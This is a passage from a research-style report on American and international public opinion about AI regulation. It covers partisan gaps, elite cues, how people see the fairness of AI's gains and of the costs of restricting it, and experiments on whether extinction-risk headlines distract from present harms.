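A better experiment would describe the same license or pause to everyone and randomly name the Commerce Department, a new independent agency, a state regulator or an international body as the enforcer. It could also vary whether the president can dismiss the agency's head. If giving the president that power reduced support mainly among the party out of office, an agency with more protection from the president might regain their support. If support fell in both parties whenever the enforcer was part of government, changing who appoints or dismisses its head would probably not help much.

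## Partisanship and the risk of polarization

Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans want stricter rules for AI, and they give almost the same answers about keeping it under human control. The gap between them can be 12 to 24 points when a question offers lighter regulation as an alternative or asks whether the government has done enough. Researchers disagree about whether this agreement will last, because party leaders have only recently begun to take clear positions.

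### How far apart the parties are

The AI Policy Institute calls party differences in its June 2026 survey "negligible". It reports gaps of one to six points on the main safety questions and says the widest gap in the study was 11 points, on export controls. However, the detailed results in the institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) include several wider gaps that are missing from its chart of party differences.

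| Measure, or first of two options | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 73% | 56% | Democrats +17 |
| No local data centers, or data centers with no AI rules | 63% | 49% | Democrats +14 |
| Formal safety review, or light-touch oversight | 76% | 64% | Democrats +12 |
| Focus on safety review, or on AI opportunity | 74% | 62% | Democrats +12 |
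| Required review, or voluntary review | 70% | 62% | Democrats +8 |
| Mandatory standards, or no regulation | 82% | 77% | Democrats +5 |
| Guaranteed off switch | 88% | 83% | Democrats +5 |
| No AI smarter than humans until companies can control it | 84% | 83% | Democrats +1 |
| Bill requiring safety tests | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| Formal safety review under consideration at the White House | 64% | 66% | Republicans +2 |
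| Government testing for national security risks | 56% | 65% | Republicans +9 |
| Export controls on AI | 61% | 72% | Republicans +11 |

Sampling error alone could produce a party gap of about ten points in this survey, so more than half of these results are compatible with no difference between the parties. The gap on the temporary ban is too wide for sampling error alone to explain, and it is about the same between people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 (72%) and those who voted for Donald Trump (56%). The party gap on export controls is less certain, because Harris and Trump voters were only two points apart (64% and 66%).

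The gap between the parties seems to depend on the format of the question. On the survey's eight support-or-oppose questions, Democrats were never more than six points ahead. Their larger leads all came from forced-choice questions. A Republican who prefers light-touch oversight can still support a safety review, but will probably choose light-touch oversight if it is offered. Asking only whether people approve of a proposal may therefore understate the disagreement between the parties.

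Two questions about formal safety review also suggest that people respond to who is behind a measure. Republican support was similar in both, at 66% and 64%. Democratic support was 64% when the question mentioned White House officials considering the review, and 76% when it mentioned only unnamed officials. Some Democrats may have been reluctant to endorse an idea from Trump's White House. The White House question asked people to support or oppose the review, while the other was a forced choice, but format alone would explain the difference only if it affected Democrats and not Republicans.

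The parties were further apart in February and March 2026, when 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said that government had done too little to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). Because the question was about the government's record, Democrats could use their answers to criticize the Trump administration, and Republicans could use theirs to defend it. The gap may therefore be larger than their disagreement about any particular rule.

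Annenberg describes AI regulation as less polarized than other issues, but it bases that comparison on a separate question about whether Harris would have done a better job than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. This 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight issues, but the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were only 10 or 11 points larger. A better sign of weak party lines is that 22% in each party thought Harris and Trump would have done about the same on AI, compared with 6% to 12% on those three other issues.

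Beliefs about AI divided people more than party did. Among adults who expected AI to have a very negative impact on the country, 83% thought government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive impact. These groups are opposite extremes, though, and only 7% of adults expected a very positive impact.

In an April 2025 poll by political scientists at UMass Amherst, 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans favored strict government regulation of AI. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, conclude that the parties are "of one mind" and report that party made no significant difference once they controlled for ideology, age, education and other characteristics. But most conservatives are Republicans and most liberals are Democrats, so controlling for ideology removes much of the difference between the parties.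 The result suggests that a conservative Democrat and a conservative Republican would give similar answers, though support among Democrats overall was still 12 points higher than among Republicans.

Labow reports that in late September 2026, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, yet similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritize human control. The parties sometimes agree on severe measures too. After considering arguments on both sides, 77% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans told the Program for Public Consultation that they favored a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it.

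### Signs of a growing divide

The party more supportive of developing AI has already changed once. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) cites a 2019 report by Zhang and Dafoe in which Democrats were more supportive. But in the daily survey described in *Support for AI Development* (2024), Republican support appears to pass Democratic support in December 2024, the month after Trump won the presidential election. If people's positions had come from lasting party values, they probably would not have changed so easily.

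Republicans and Democrats have also moved further apart in their views of AI companies. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks well-known companies by reputation, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). The gap grew in the same direction for other companies, including Nvidia and Meta. Anthropic, which entered the ranking in 2026, had a gap of only one point. Earlier that year, the administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and this dispute may have kept Republicans from viewing the company as favorably as its competitors.

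In the same poll, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. The 35% figure is hard to reconcile with the newspaper's statement that Democrats have "almost no favorable view" of AI companies, so the change is probably less extreme than the newspaper suggests.

In the data that Bullock and colleagues analyzed, people who trusted AI companies more were less supportive of slowing AI development. If Republicans continue to warm to these companies and Democrats continue to cool on them, the party gap on restrictions could widen.

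Views about jobs may be dividing along party lines too. Bloom and Makridis (2026) found in *The Politics of AI* that workers' perceived risk of losing their jobs did not differ significantly by party through 2025, but that a gap of 4.2 points had appeared by early 2026. At about the same time, Annenberg found that 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans worried that AI would cost them their job or reduce their hours. The questions differ, and worry about shorter hours may explain part of Annenberg's much larger gap.

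In a non-experimental survey of about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada, Borwein and colleagues sorted people into four groups by their beliefs about AI's economic effects. Dolan (2026) reports in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that people who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay or stop job losses, while optimists preferred retraining and education. These beliefs tended to align with party, which could make it easy for politicians to turn AI into a partisan issue.

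*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports that supporters of the German Greens and the American Democrats were more in favor of moderating AI systems than supporters of other parties. The paper attributes this to signals from party leaders, because supporters' views mirrored the leaders' statements. But people also choose parties that already share their views, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

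### How a new issue becomes partisan

Few people study AI policy closely, so many may follow a party or leader they trust. A speech, a vote or just the name of a bill's sponsor can show supporters which position their side takes, and political scientists call such a signal an elite cue. Supporters of different parties have little reason to disagree when both parties send the same cue, but if the cues conflict, people with similar worries about AI can end up on different sides.

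People know little about how AI works, so partisan cues could influence their opinions about it. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people in the United States, Germany and Italy, asking how systems such as ChatGPT work and offering three answers. Only 24% chose the correct answer, prediction, compared with the 33% or so expected from random guessing.

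Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can trigger a partisan divide: how politicians define the problem, what kind of rule they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the issue falls into. They studied four laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado, and in late 2021 and early 2022 they surveyed 129 state legislative offices, about 2% of those they contacted. About 43 of the respondents were Democrats, so a finding of no significant party difference could reflect the small sample.

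How supporters defined the problem mattered for a 2019 Idaho bill on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. Supporters first argued that such software could be racially biased, which opponents disputed. The sponsor then shifted to transparency, arguing that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. Legislators removed the requirement to show that the software was free of bias, kept the requirement for public access, and passed the bill unanimously.

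In Illinois, party support for AI regulation varied with the kind of rule. In 2019 both parties supported a law that made employers notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against an amendment requiring certain employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity, even though it had no enforcement provisions. The legislators' survey answers fit this pattern. The parties did not differ significantly on requiring risk assessments for some AI products, but 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans preferred formal regulation to softer oversight or self-regulation.

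Colorado's experience suggests that partisan division over AI bills may depend on who takes part in the debate. In 2021, insurance associations and chambers of commerce testified against a bill on AI in insurance pricing or asked for major changes, while civil rights and consumer groups supported it. The bill passed on a party-line vote. The following year, more Republicans supported a bill that paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools, after six academics testified or submitted testimony in its favor. The academics may have reassured Republicans, but the second bill also restricted government agencies instead of private insurers, which could explain the added Republican support just as well.

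The policy area matters because parties already have positions on labor, crime and the environment. Politicians can sometimes choose an area where agreement is easier, which Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". The AI Policy Institute's results may reflect something similar. Republicans supported testing more than Democrats did when it was about national security, while Democrats were more supportive of keeping out data centers, which already raise environmental objections.

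Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that passed, and all four concerned particular uses of AI. The cases still suggest where agreement on dangerous AI would be vulnerable. Loss of control is a new problem that neither party is identified with, which should help preserve agreement. But licensing and pauses are formal regulation, which already divided the legislators.

### The signals from party leaders

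Political leaders sent their clearest opposing signals in September 2026. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry should slow down, Trump played down the danger and argued that "whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He also said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). Barack Obama urged Democrats to campaign on AI and present a plan for safety. Later that month, Sanders and Casar announced their proposal to pause advanced AI development.

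Republican leaders, however, have sent mixed signals. Trump acknowledged a need for some regulation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails". In 2025, 17 Republican governors opposed a provision to stop states from regulating AI, and the Senate removed it 99 to 1. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) describes how Republican leaders twice failed to attach such a provision to must-pass bills, after which Trump signed an executive order seeking a light national framework. The White House has also clashed with Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, and with Republicans in Utah over state AI rules. Dean Ball, who helped write the administration's AI plan, told Politico that most Republican voters didn't believe having no regulation was best.

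An online poll of 1,007 likely voters, *Trump and AI* (2026), began two days after Trump's remarks. In it, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans prioritized safety over innovation in AI. Among Republicans, 77% approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy. Most of the other 60% were unsure about his AI policy rather than opposed to it.

Many Republicans also didn't know or didn't agree on where Trump stood. When asked what he prioritized, 42% said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% weren't sure. Since 73% preferred safety themselves, at least

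73 + 42 − 100 = 15%

of Republicans preferred safety while believing that Trump put innovation first. These people held a different priority from the one they attributed to their party's leader. But two days is too short for a new position to reach most voters, and choosing safety as a priority doesn't commit anyone to a pause.

Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant lead. In the AP-NORC poll at the end of the month, 23% trusted Democrats more, 21% Republicans, and 39% neither. According to Ortutay and Sanders, only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better on the issue.

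### What experiments show about party cues

Experiments that link an AI restriction to a party or leader are hard to find. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) comes close. It had some respondents read about Democratic candidates using AI deceptively and others about Republican candidates doing so, and it measured support for stopping powerful AI systems "for the time being". But this links a party to the misuse of AI, not to a ban, so it can't show how Republicans would react if Trump opposed a ban or Democrats proposed one.

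In a late 2024 experiment with 11,418 respondents, Battiston and colleagues gave some of them a fictitious political statement about automation and AI that named no party. Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. An optimistic statement lowered this share by 2.6 points and a pessimistic one raised it by 6.7, a gap of 9.3 points. A balanced statement raised it by 4.0 points.

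The statements also brought people's views closer together. Those who already had positive beliefs about the technologies were more affected by the pessimistic statement, and those with negative beliefs by the optimistic one. Battiston and colleagues suggest that AI may therefore not follow the usual path to polarization. The experiment is good evidence about the effect of arguments, but it dealt mostly with jobs and productivity and left out party labels, which might lead people to reject an argument from the other side.

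The best available evidence on those labels comes from trade policy and is only an analogy. In two experiments, Ma and Miles (2025) randomly varied the parties' positions on a hypothetical free trade agreement. Support fell significantly when respondents learned that their own party opposed the agreement or that the other party supported it. If opinions on AI policy work the same way, Republican support for a pause could fall because Democrats propose it, even if Trump says nothing. The same effect would explain why Democratic support was lower for a review under consideration at the White House.

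The analogy could also mislead because many people may have no strong feelings about a hypothetical trade agreement, whereas 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans in the UMass poll thought AI would threaten the future of humanity. People with that fear might resist a partisan cue. An experiment could test this by describing the same license to everyone and telling each person, at random, that Trump opposes it, that Democrats propose it, that both parties support it, or nothing about either party.

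### Whether the agreement will last

Shared concern could plausibly keep the parties together. Republicans continued to choose safety after Trump's remarks, and Republican politicians are divided. Partisan gaps can also shrink. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found some sign that the gap narrowed between 2022 and 2023, when a majority of Republican officials came to support government regulation.

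Polarization seems more likely over specific measures than over the general aim. Most of the agreement predates any sustained campaign by party leaders, and people who are unsure of their party's position have not yet had to choose between it and their own. Supporters of the two parties already differ by 17 points on a temporary ban when the alternative is no regulation, even though most voters have not yet heard their leaders argue about a ban.

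If opposition from Republican leaders lowered Republican support by 9 points, about the difference between the two opposing statements in the Battiston experiment, 68% of Republicans would still choose mandatory standards over no regulation. Republican support for the temporary ban would fall from 56% to 47%, losing its majority but probably not its lead. Opposition from a president whom most Republicans admire could have a much larger effect than a statement from a fictitious politician, and people would hear it repeatedly.

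Agreement that AI should stay under human control will probably outlast agreement on bans or licensing. Support for a specific measure may depend heavily on who proposes it. In an AI Policy Institute survey, 70% of Republicans and 68% of Democrats supported a bill to protect AI company employees who report safety risks. The survey named one Republican and one Democratic sponsor. It had no version without the sponsors, so their effect is unknown, but voters have less reason to treat a proposal as the other side's idea when it has supporters from both parties.

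## Who gains and who pays: perceived fairness

Support for restricting AI may depend on whether people think AI's gains and losses are fairly shared, and on whether they think the burden of a restriction would be. Someone who expects AI to enrich a few companies at everyone else's expense has a reason to want it restricted, while someone who expects a pause to hurt small businesses or patients has a reason to oppose one. Pollsters have often asked who will gain from AI, but hardly ever who would be hurt by restricting it.

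### Whom people expect to gain

In May 2026, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,549 adult US citizens how likely it was that AI "will create economic gains that benefit everyone". With no "not sure" option, 36% thought this likely (8% very and 28% somewhat), while 24% answered "slightly unlikely" and 39% "very unlikely". Blue Rose Research tests messages for Democrats, but its survey two months earlier found a similar split on a differently worded question. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports that 36% trusted leaders in government and the technology industry who say that AI's productivity will benefit everyone, and 56% distrusted them.

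"Benefit everyone" is a demanding standard, so a person who expects most people to gain and a few to lose could answer "unlikely" without thinking the outcome unfair. Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) includes a more direct question about who would gain, from a June 2026 Ipsos survey of 1,533 American workers. In that survey, 51% said widespread use of AI at work would only or mostly benefit owners and executives, and 6% said it would only or mostly benefit workers. Groundwork is an advocacy group concerned with inequality, but its sponsorship is unlikely to explain a 45-point gap.

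Many of these people still expect AI to make the country richer, but they seem to doubt that they will get much of the gain. According to JUST Capital (2026), a nonprofit that surveys the public about corporate conduct, the share expecting AI to have a positive effect on economic growth rose from 47% in fall 2025 to 59% in summer 2026.

This doubt goes with a bleak view of AI in general. YouGov (2026) found that 55% of people who thought shared gains were likely were also optimistic about AI's long-term impact on society. Since 36% of the sample thought shared gains were likely, this group accounts for about

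0.55 × 36 ≈ 20

of the 25% who were optimistic overall. Among the people who thought shared gains were unlikely, only about 8% can have been optimistic.

People can be pessimistic without supporting restrictions. The poll's closest measure of such support was a question on pace, in which 71% said that AI was moving too fast. YouGov reports the answers by age and party, but not by whether people expected shared gains. Adults under 30 were more likely than older people to expect shared gains and less likely to say AI was moving too fast. Democrats were more doubtful than Republicans about shared gains, and more of them thought AI was moving too fast. These patterns fit the idea that perceived unfairness raises support for restriction, but age groups and parties differ in many other ways.

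### Sharing the gains instead of limiting AI

People who expect AI's gains to be shared unfairly may want a fairer split rather than slower AI development. In a JUST Capital survey, 65% said everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies create, and the result varied little with income. A cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits was the most popular method in nearly every group. In June 2026, Verasight found that nearly seven in ten Americans would require AI companies to transfer half their stock to a public fund. Support was still 64% among people who learned that Bernie Sanders backed the idea, according to InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* (2026).

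A public fund is worth more if AI companies prosper, so its supporters have some reason to let development continue. But a person could want both a fund and a pause. Polls that cover only one remedy can't show which one people would choose.

Experiments on how exposure to AI affects policy preferences have had mixed results. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom use generative AI. Those who used it did not see a greater risk to their own jobs and became more positive about the technology, yet they also became more supportive of progressive social policy. In an experiment by Anelli and coauthors, summarized by Battiston and colleagues, workers watched videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for AI regulation and an automation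 tax, but not for traditional redistribution. Workers who see AI do their own work may find limits on the technology more relevant than a larger welfare state.

### News about job replacement

In an early experiment, Heinrich and Witko (2025) tested whether information about jobs changes support for regulation (*Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*). They told one group how technology would affect routine, repetitive work and another how it would affect white-collar, cognitive work, and compared both with a placebo group. They expected the information to raise support for regulation, especially among people whose own type of work it described.

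This design helps separate self-interest from concern for society. Office workers who cared only about their own jobs would react to news about office work and ignore news about routine work, while people who cared only about society would react equally to both.

On average, people reacted only modestly. Those who knew more about technology reacted strongly and in the way Heinrich and Witko had expected.

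Knowledge may have made a difference because people who understand a technology find it easier to believe that it can replace workers. They may also have more exposed jobs. In a German survey of more than 2,000 people, about 43% of those with very strong AI knowledge expected that AI could soon take over their work, a higher share than among people who understood it less (The Next Web's *TU Darmstadt found the people who know AI best fear it most*). Another possibility is that knowledgeable people read more carefully. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it randomly assigned the news but not people's knowledge.

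The later experiment by Battiston and colleagues gives some evidence that careful reading matters. Its main effects roughly doubled when the analysis included only people who made fewer than three mistakes on questions about the text. Knowledge of AI made no significant difference, but the experiment tested this knowledge poorly, with a question about how language models work.

The results also suggest that people respond to news about jobs out of concern for society. The pessimistic statement made people 12 points more likely to mention job losses when they explained their view on political intervention, but it did not make them think they were more likely to lose their own jobs.

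However, wanting politicians to act is different from wanting AI restricted. Reading a pessimistic statement slightly raised support for constraints on large technology companies, such as stronger regulation or breaking up monopolies, but reading an optimistic or balanced one raised it by a similar amount.

### Jobs and the choice of what to ban

Ehret (2022), in *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*, came closer to measuring support for a coercive measure. In a 2019 survey, 932 people in five countries saw pairs of hypothetical AI systems, described as algorithms, and chose which one the government should prohibit. The systems varied at random in seven features, including the risk of unemployment for people like the respondent, whether they created new jobs, and whether they discriminated. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the probability that respondents chose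 a system for prohibition.

| Country | High unemployment risk | Creates new jobs | Discriminates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | +15 | −13 | +17 |
| United Kingdom | +11 | −14 | +10 |
| Chile | +11 | −9 | +9 |
| China | +7 | −13 | +4 (not significant) |
| India | +7 (somewhat high risk) | −7 (weak evidence) | +2 (not significant) |

In most countries, the promise of new jobs for society as a whole offset the threat of unemployment for people like the respondent. People with different job skills reacted in much the same way. This is further evidence that narrow self-interest explains little.

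Economic gains did not make up for every kind of unfairness. People were at least as likely as average to prohibit a system that discriminated, shared private data without consent and had other serious ethical faults, even if it created jobs and carried no risk of unemployment. In Germany, they were more likely than average.

Ehret's experiment shows what makes people more likely to ban one system than another, but not how many people want any ban, because every participant had to prohibit something. The samples were also small, made up of volunteers, and collected before ChatGPT was released.

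### Income, education and exposed jobs

In the seven-country survey by Lundgren and Tallberg, support for regulating AI rose with both education and income, and did not differ significantly by occupation. If self-interest drove support, we would expect it to be highest among the people with the most to lose. Groundwork Collaborative found that 19% of workers with a high school education thought AI would improve their own jobs, compared with 46% of those with a college degree.

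One explanation is that better-off people like regulation in general but are less keen on limits. Respondents with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job were less inclined to put safety ahead of innovation than other respondents were. *New Zealanders respond to strict regulation of artificial intelligence* draws on about 48,000 survey responses about strict regulation that would limit the development and use of AI. Support was higher in economically deprived areas but had no significant association with education or with how secure people felt in their jobs. If poorer New Zealanders supported regulation to protect their own jobs, support should have been higher among people who felt less secure in them.

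People may also struggle to tell whether AI will help or hurt them. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that models differ widely on which occupations are vulnerable. *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations* (Green, Grant and colleagues, 2025) found in a representative British survey that only 10% of workers expected to gain from AI, while 24% expected to lose. The two groups supported redistribution about equally. This study also measured support for redistribution rather than restriction, so it can't show whether people who expect to lose are more likely to support a pause.

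A general belief that the economy is unfair may matter more than a person's own prospects. EIG's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion* found that American workers who thought hard work was valued less than it used to be were among the most likely to worry about AI's effect on their careers. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (2026), an experiment registered in June, could connect such beliefs to policy. It randomly varies what people learn about capital, then measures their support for AI regulation, redistribution and taxes on capital. No results seem to have appeared yet.

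### Who would bear the cost of a restriction

Who a restriction hurts depends on its design. A pause on frontier models would first hurt a few large developers and their investors. Customers might then wait longer for better products, and patients for new medicines. A licensing rule could be hardest on small developers, because a review that costs $5 million hardly matters to a company with billions in revenue but could bankrupt a start-up. Officials could avoid this by requiring licenses only for models that take enormous amounts of computation. Poorer countries might also lose access to useful systems without having a say in the rule.

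No published experiment appears to have randomly varied who bears the cost of a pause or license, or whether they get compensation. The closest polls mention costs to companies. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority of the 2,299 registered voters in a March 2025 survey preferred stricter AI rules even if these made American companies less competitive.

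Blue Rose Research asked whether the government should prioritize helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if this limited technology companies' profits, or keeping companies innovating. Respondents preferred helping workers by 58% to 20%, and Trump voters did so by 50% to 24%. The wording favored helping workers, since it said the innovation option would let companies profit "while eliminating jobs in the US". The question also combined a cost to companies with a benefit to workers, so the results can't show how people would react to the cost alone.

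When Blue Rose asked how to pay for a program to protect workers, 49% chose a tax on the companies that profit most from AI and 27% a tax on people with more than $50 million. The company tax was about as popular among Trump voters (50%) as among Harris voters (47%). Respondents could not choose a tax on ordinary households or higher prices for AI services. These polls suggest that people don't mind AI companies paying, but they don't show how much support a pause would lose if its cost fell on the respondent or on people with low incomes.

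### What climate policy suggests

Researchers have studied this question much more thoroughly for climate taxes and laws, which offer an analogy to AI restrictions but no direct evidence about them. The correlations below pool 89 datasets from 33 countries, with 119,465 participants. Each correlation uses only the datasets that measured that predictor.

| Predictor | Correlation with support for climate taxes and laws |
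|---|---|
| Perceived fairness of the measure | 0.65 |
| Perceived effectiveness of the measure | 0.54 |
| Concern about climate change | 0.48 |
| Perceived risk from climate change | 0.31 |
| Trust | 0.23 |
| Conservative or right-wing views | −0.18 |
| Knowledge about climate change | 0.14 |
| Education | 0.13 |
| Age | −0.07 |
| Income | 0.04 |

Perceived fairness alone accounts for about 42% of the variance in support (0.65²), compared with about 10% for perceived risk. In the 2023 American data on AI, perceived risk alone accounted for 36% to 41%. But Bullock and colleagues didn't measure whether people thought slowing or banning AI would be fair, so we can't tell from their survey whether perceived fairness would predict support as strongly as perceived risk does.

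Support for a climate measure had a correlation of 0.73 with whether people thought it treated different groups fairly, but only 0.17 with whether they thought it was fair "for me". This fits the experiments on jobs, in which people responded to effects on society at least as much as to their own prospects. If the same is true of AI restrictions, a rule that hurts poorer people could lose support even among people it doesn't harm.

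These correlations may overstate how much fairness matters, because people who like a policy for other reasons will tend to call it fair. Experiments are more convincing. *Limiting support for environmental policies* (Bergquist, 2024) found in four experiments that unfairness was a bigger barrier to support for environmental taxes than high cost or ineffectiveness. The experiments covered taxes on meat, plastic and carbon in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, according to climatepsyched's *The most important factor to gain support for climate policies*. When a tax fell disproportionately on poor people, participants also thought it less effective and trusted policymakers less.

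A limit on a few AI companies may not provoke the same reaction. A household that pays $300 a year in fuel tax loses 1% of an income of $30,000 but only 0.2% of an income of $150,000. Poorer people can see this cost whenever they buy fuel. Households pay nothing directly under a cap on training computation, and the harm to them, such as a medicine that arrives later, is hard to notice.

The climate data also cover only taxes and laws directed at the public, not rules aimed at particular professions, which are the most relevant kind for AI. Fairness was more strongly related to support for regulations (0.78) than for taxes and other economic measures (0.57), so we can't assume that it matters less whenever a policy isn't a tax. Its importance may depend more on whether the policy restricts ordinary people or a wealthy industry.

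A carbon tax and an AI pause also give people different reasons for distrust. Fairbrother notes in *Public opinion about climate policies* that research has concentrated on carbon taxes, which many people oppose largely because they distrust politicians. Some may doubt that the government will spend the revenue well. A pause raises no revenue, but officials could still apply it unfairly, for example by exempting a company with friends in the administration.

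Plans to share AI's wealth could shift some of the cost of AI restrictions onto households. At present, shareholders would bear much of the direct cost of a pause. If a public fund owned half of every AI company and paid everyone a dividend, a pause could reduce the dividend, and a poor family would feel the loss more than a rich one. Some people who now support both sharing the wealth and restricting AI might then have to choose between them.

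## Present harms and catastrophic risks: whether they compete

Some people want AI restricted because it might take their job or harm their children, and others because they fear that humans will lose control of it. Reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people less concerned about present harms. It's less clear whether concern about present harms makes people want to stop frontier development, because much narrower rules could address many of those harms.

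### The dispute

Critics say that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost privacy. In a 2023 editorial discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A British House of Lords committee also warned that exaggerated fears about human survival must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

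*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the critics' argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In this argument, such talk attracts investment to AI companies, lets their executives dominate the policy debate, turns public discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. None of these steps requires ordinary people to worry less about present harms, because the distraction could happen entirely within companies and legislatures.

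Others think the concerns reinforce each other. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* makes this argument in general terms, and Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) apply it to campaigning in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They recommend talking about jobs and children, which is much the same practical advice as the critics give, but for nearly the opposite reason. They want the public to help prevent an AI catastrophe, and they think concern about jobs and children could create demand for rules that also reduce the larger risks.

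### What headlines about extinction do to other concerns

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, testing whether reading about catastrophe makes people less concerned about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific.

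Participants saw five headlines with opening lines about AI's existential risks, its immediate dangers or its benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how significant their impact would be.

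The table compares people who read about existential risks with the control group.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
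| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
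| Impact of immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests some results would look significant by chance.

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not make AI seem less capable of causing immediate harm, and in February they made it seem more so. The only sign of distraction is the 0.42-point fall in May in how serious people thought the impact of immediate harm would be. It did not recur in June, when the sample was larger. The p-value for the June result implies a standard error of about 0.15, so the 95% confidence interval is

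0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.15, or about −0.2 to +0.4.

A simple average of the May and June results is still slightly negative, at about −0.15. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against a large distraction effect than against a small one.

In June, participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones but rated the impact of both about equally. It is odd to consider an existential catastrophe no more significant than problems such as misinformation. Perhaps many of them weren't picturing the end of humanity, or scored anything bad near the top of the scale.

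These ratings also used a separate scale for each danger, so participants could express more concern about one without expressing less about another. Hoes and Gilardi had participants rank outcomes against each other in the first two experiments, but they based their conclusion about distraction on the ratings. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said only that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

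### News coverage, legislatures and funding

The experiments showed people additional headlines without taking any away. But a newspaper that puts a story about extinction on its front page has to move another story inside, and a legislature that spends a month on frontier models has a month less to spend on regulating hiring software. A foundation with a fixed budget faces the same choice. People could therefore stay as worried as ever about present harms while nobody in power found time to address those harms.

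Swoboda and colleagues examine some of these possibilities and find little evidence for them. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction was also increasing, but they think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. They also note that many academics and civil society figures signed the best-known 2023 statement on extinction risk, so the warnings did not come only from technology executives. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk. Finding little evidence that talk of extinction diverted money or attention also does not rule out that it did.

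Recent legislation gives some reason to doubt that concerns about present harms and catastrophic risks shut each other out. California has a transparency law for frontier AI and also passed the first state law on AI companion chatbots, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay that urges safety campaigners to lead with present harms. In Congress, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to ban such chatbots for minors while other members were proposing to regulate frontier models. These examples can't settle the question, because we don't know whether there would have been more or fewer laws on present harms without the debate about extinction.

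### Protecting workers and controlling AI

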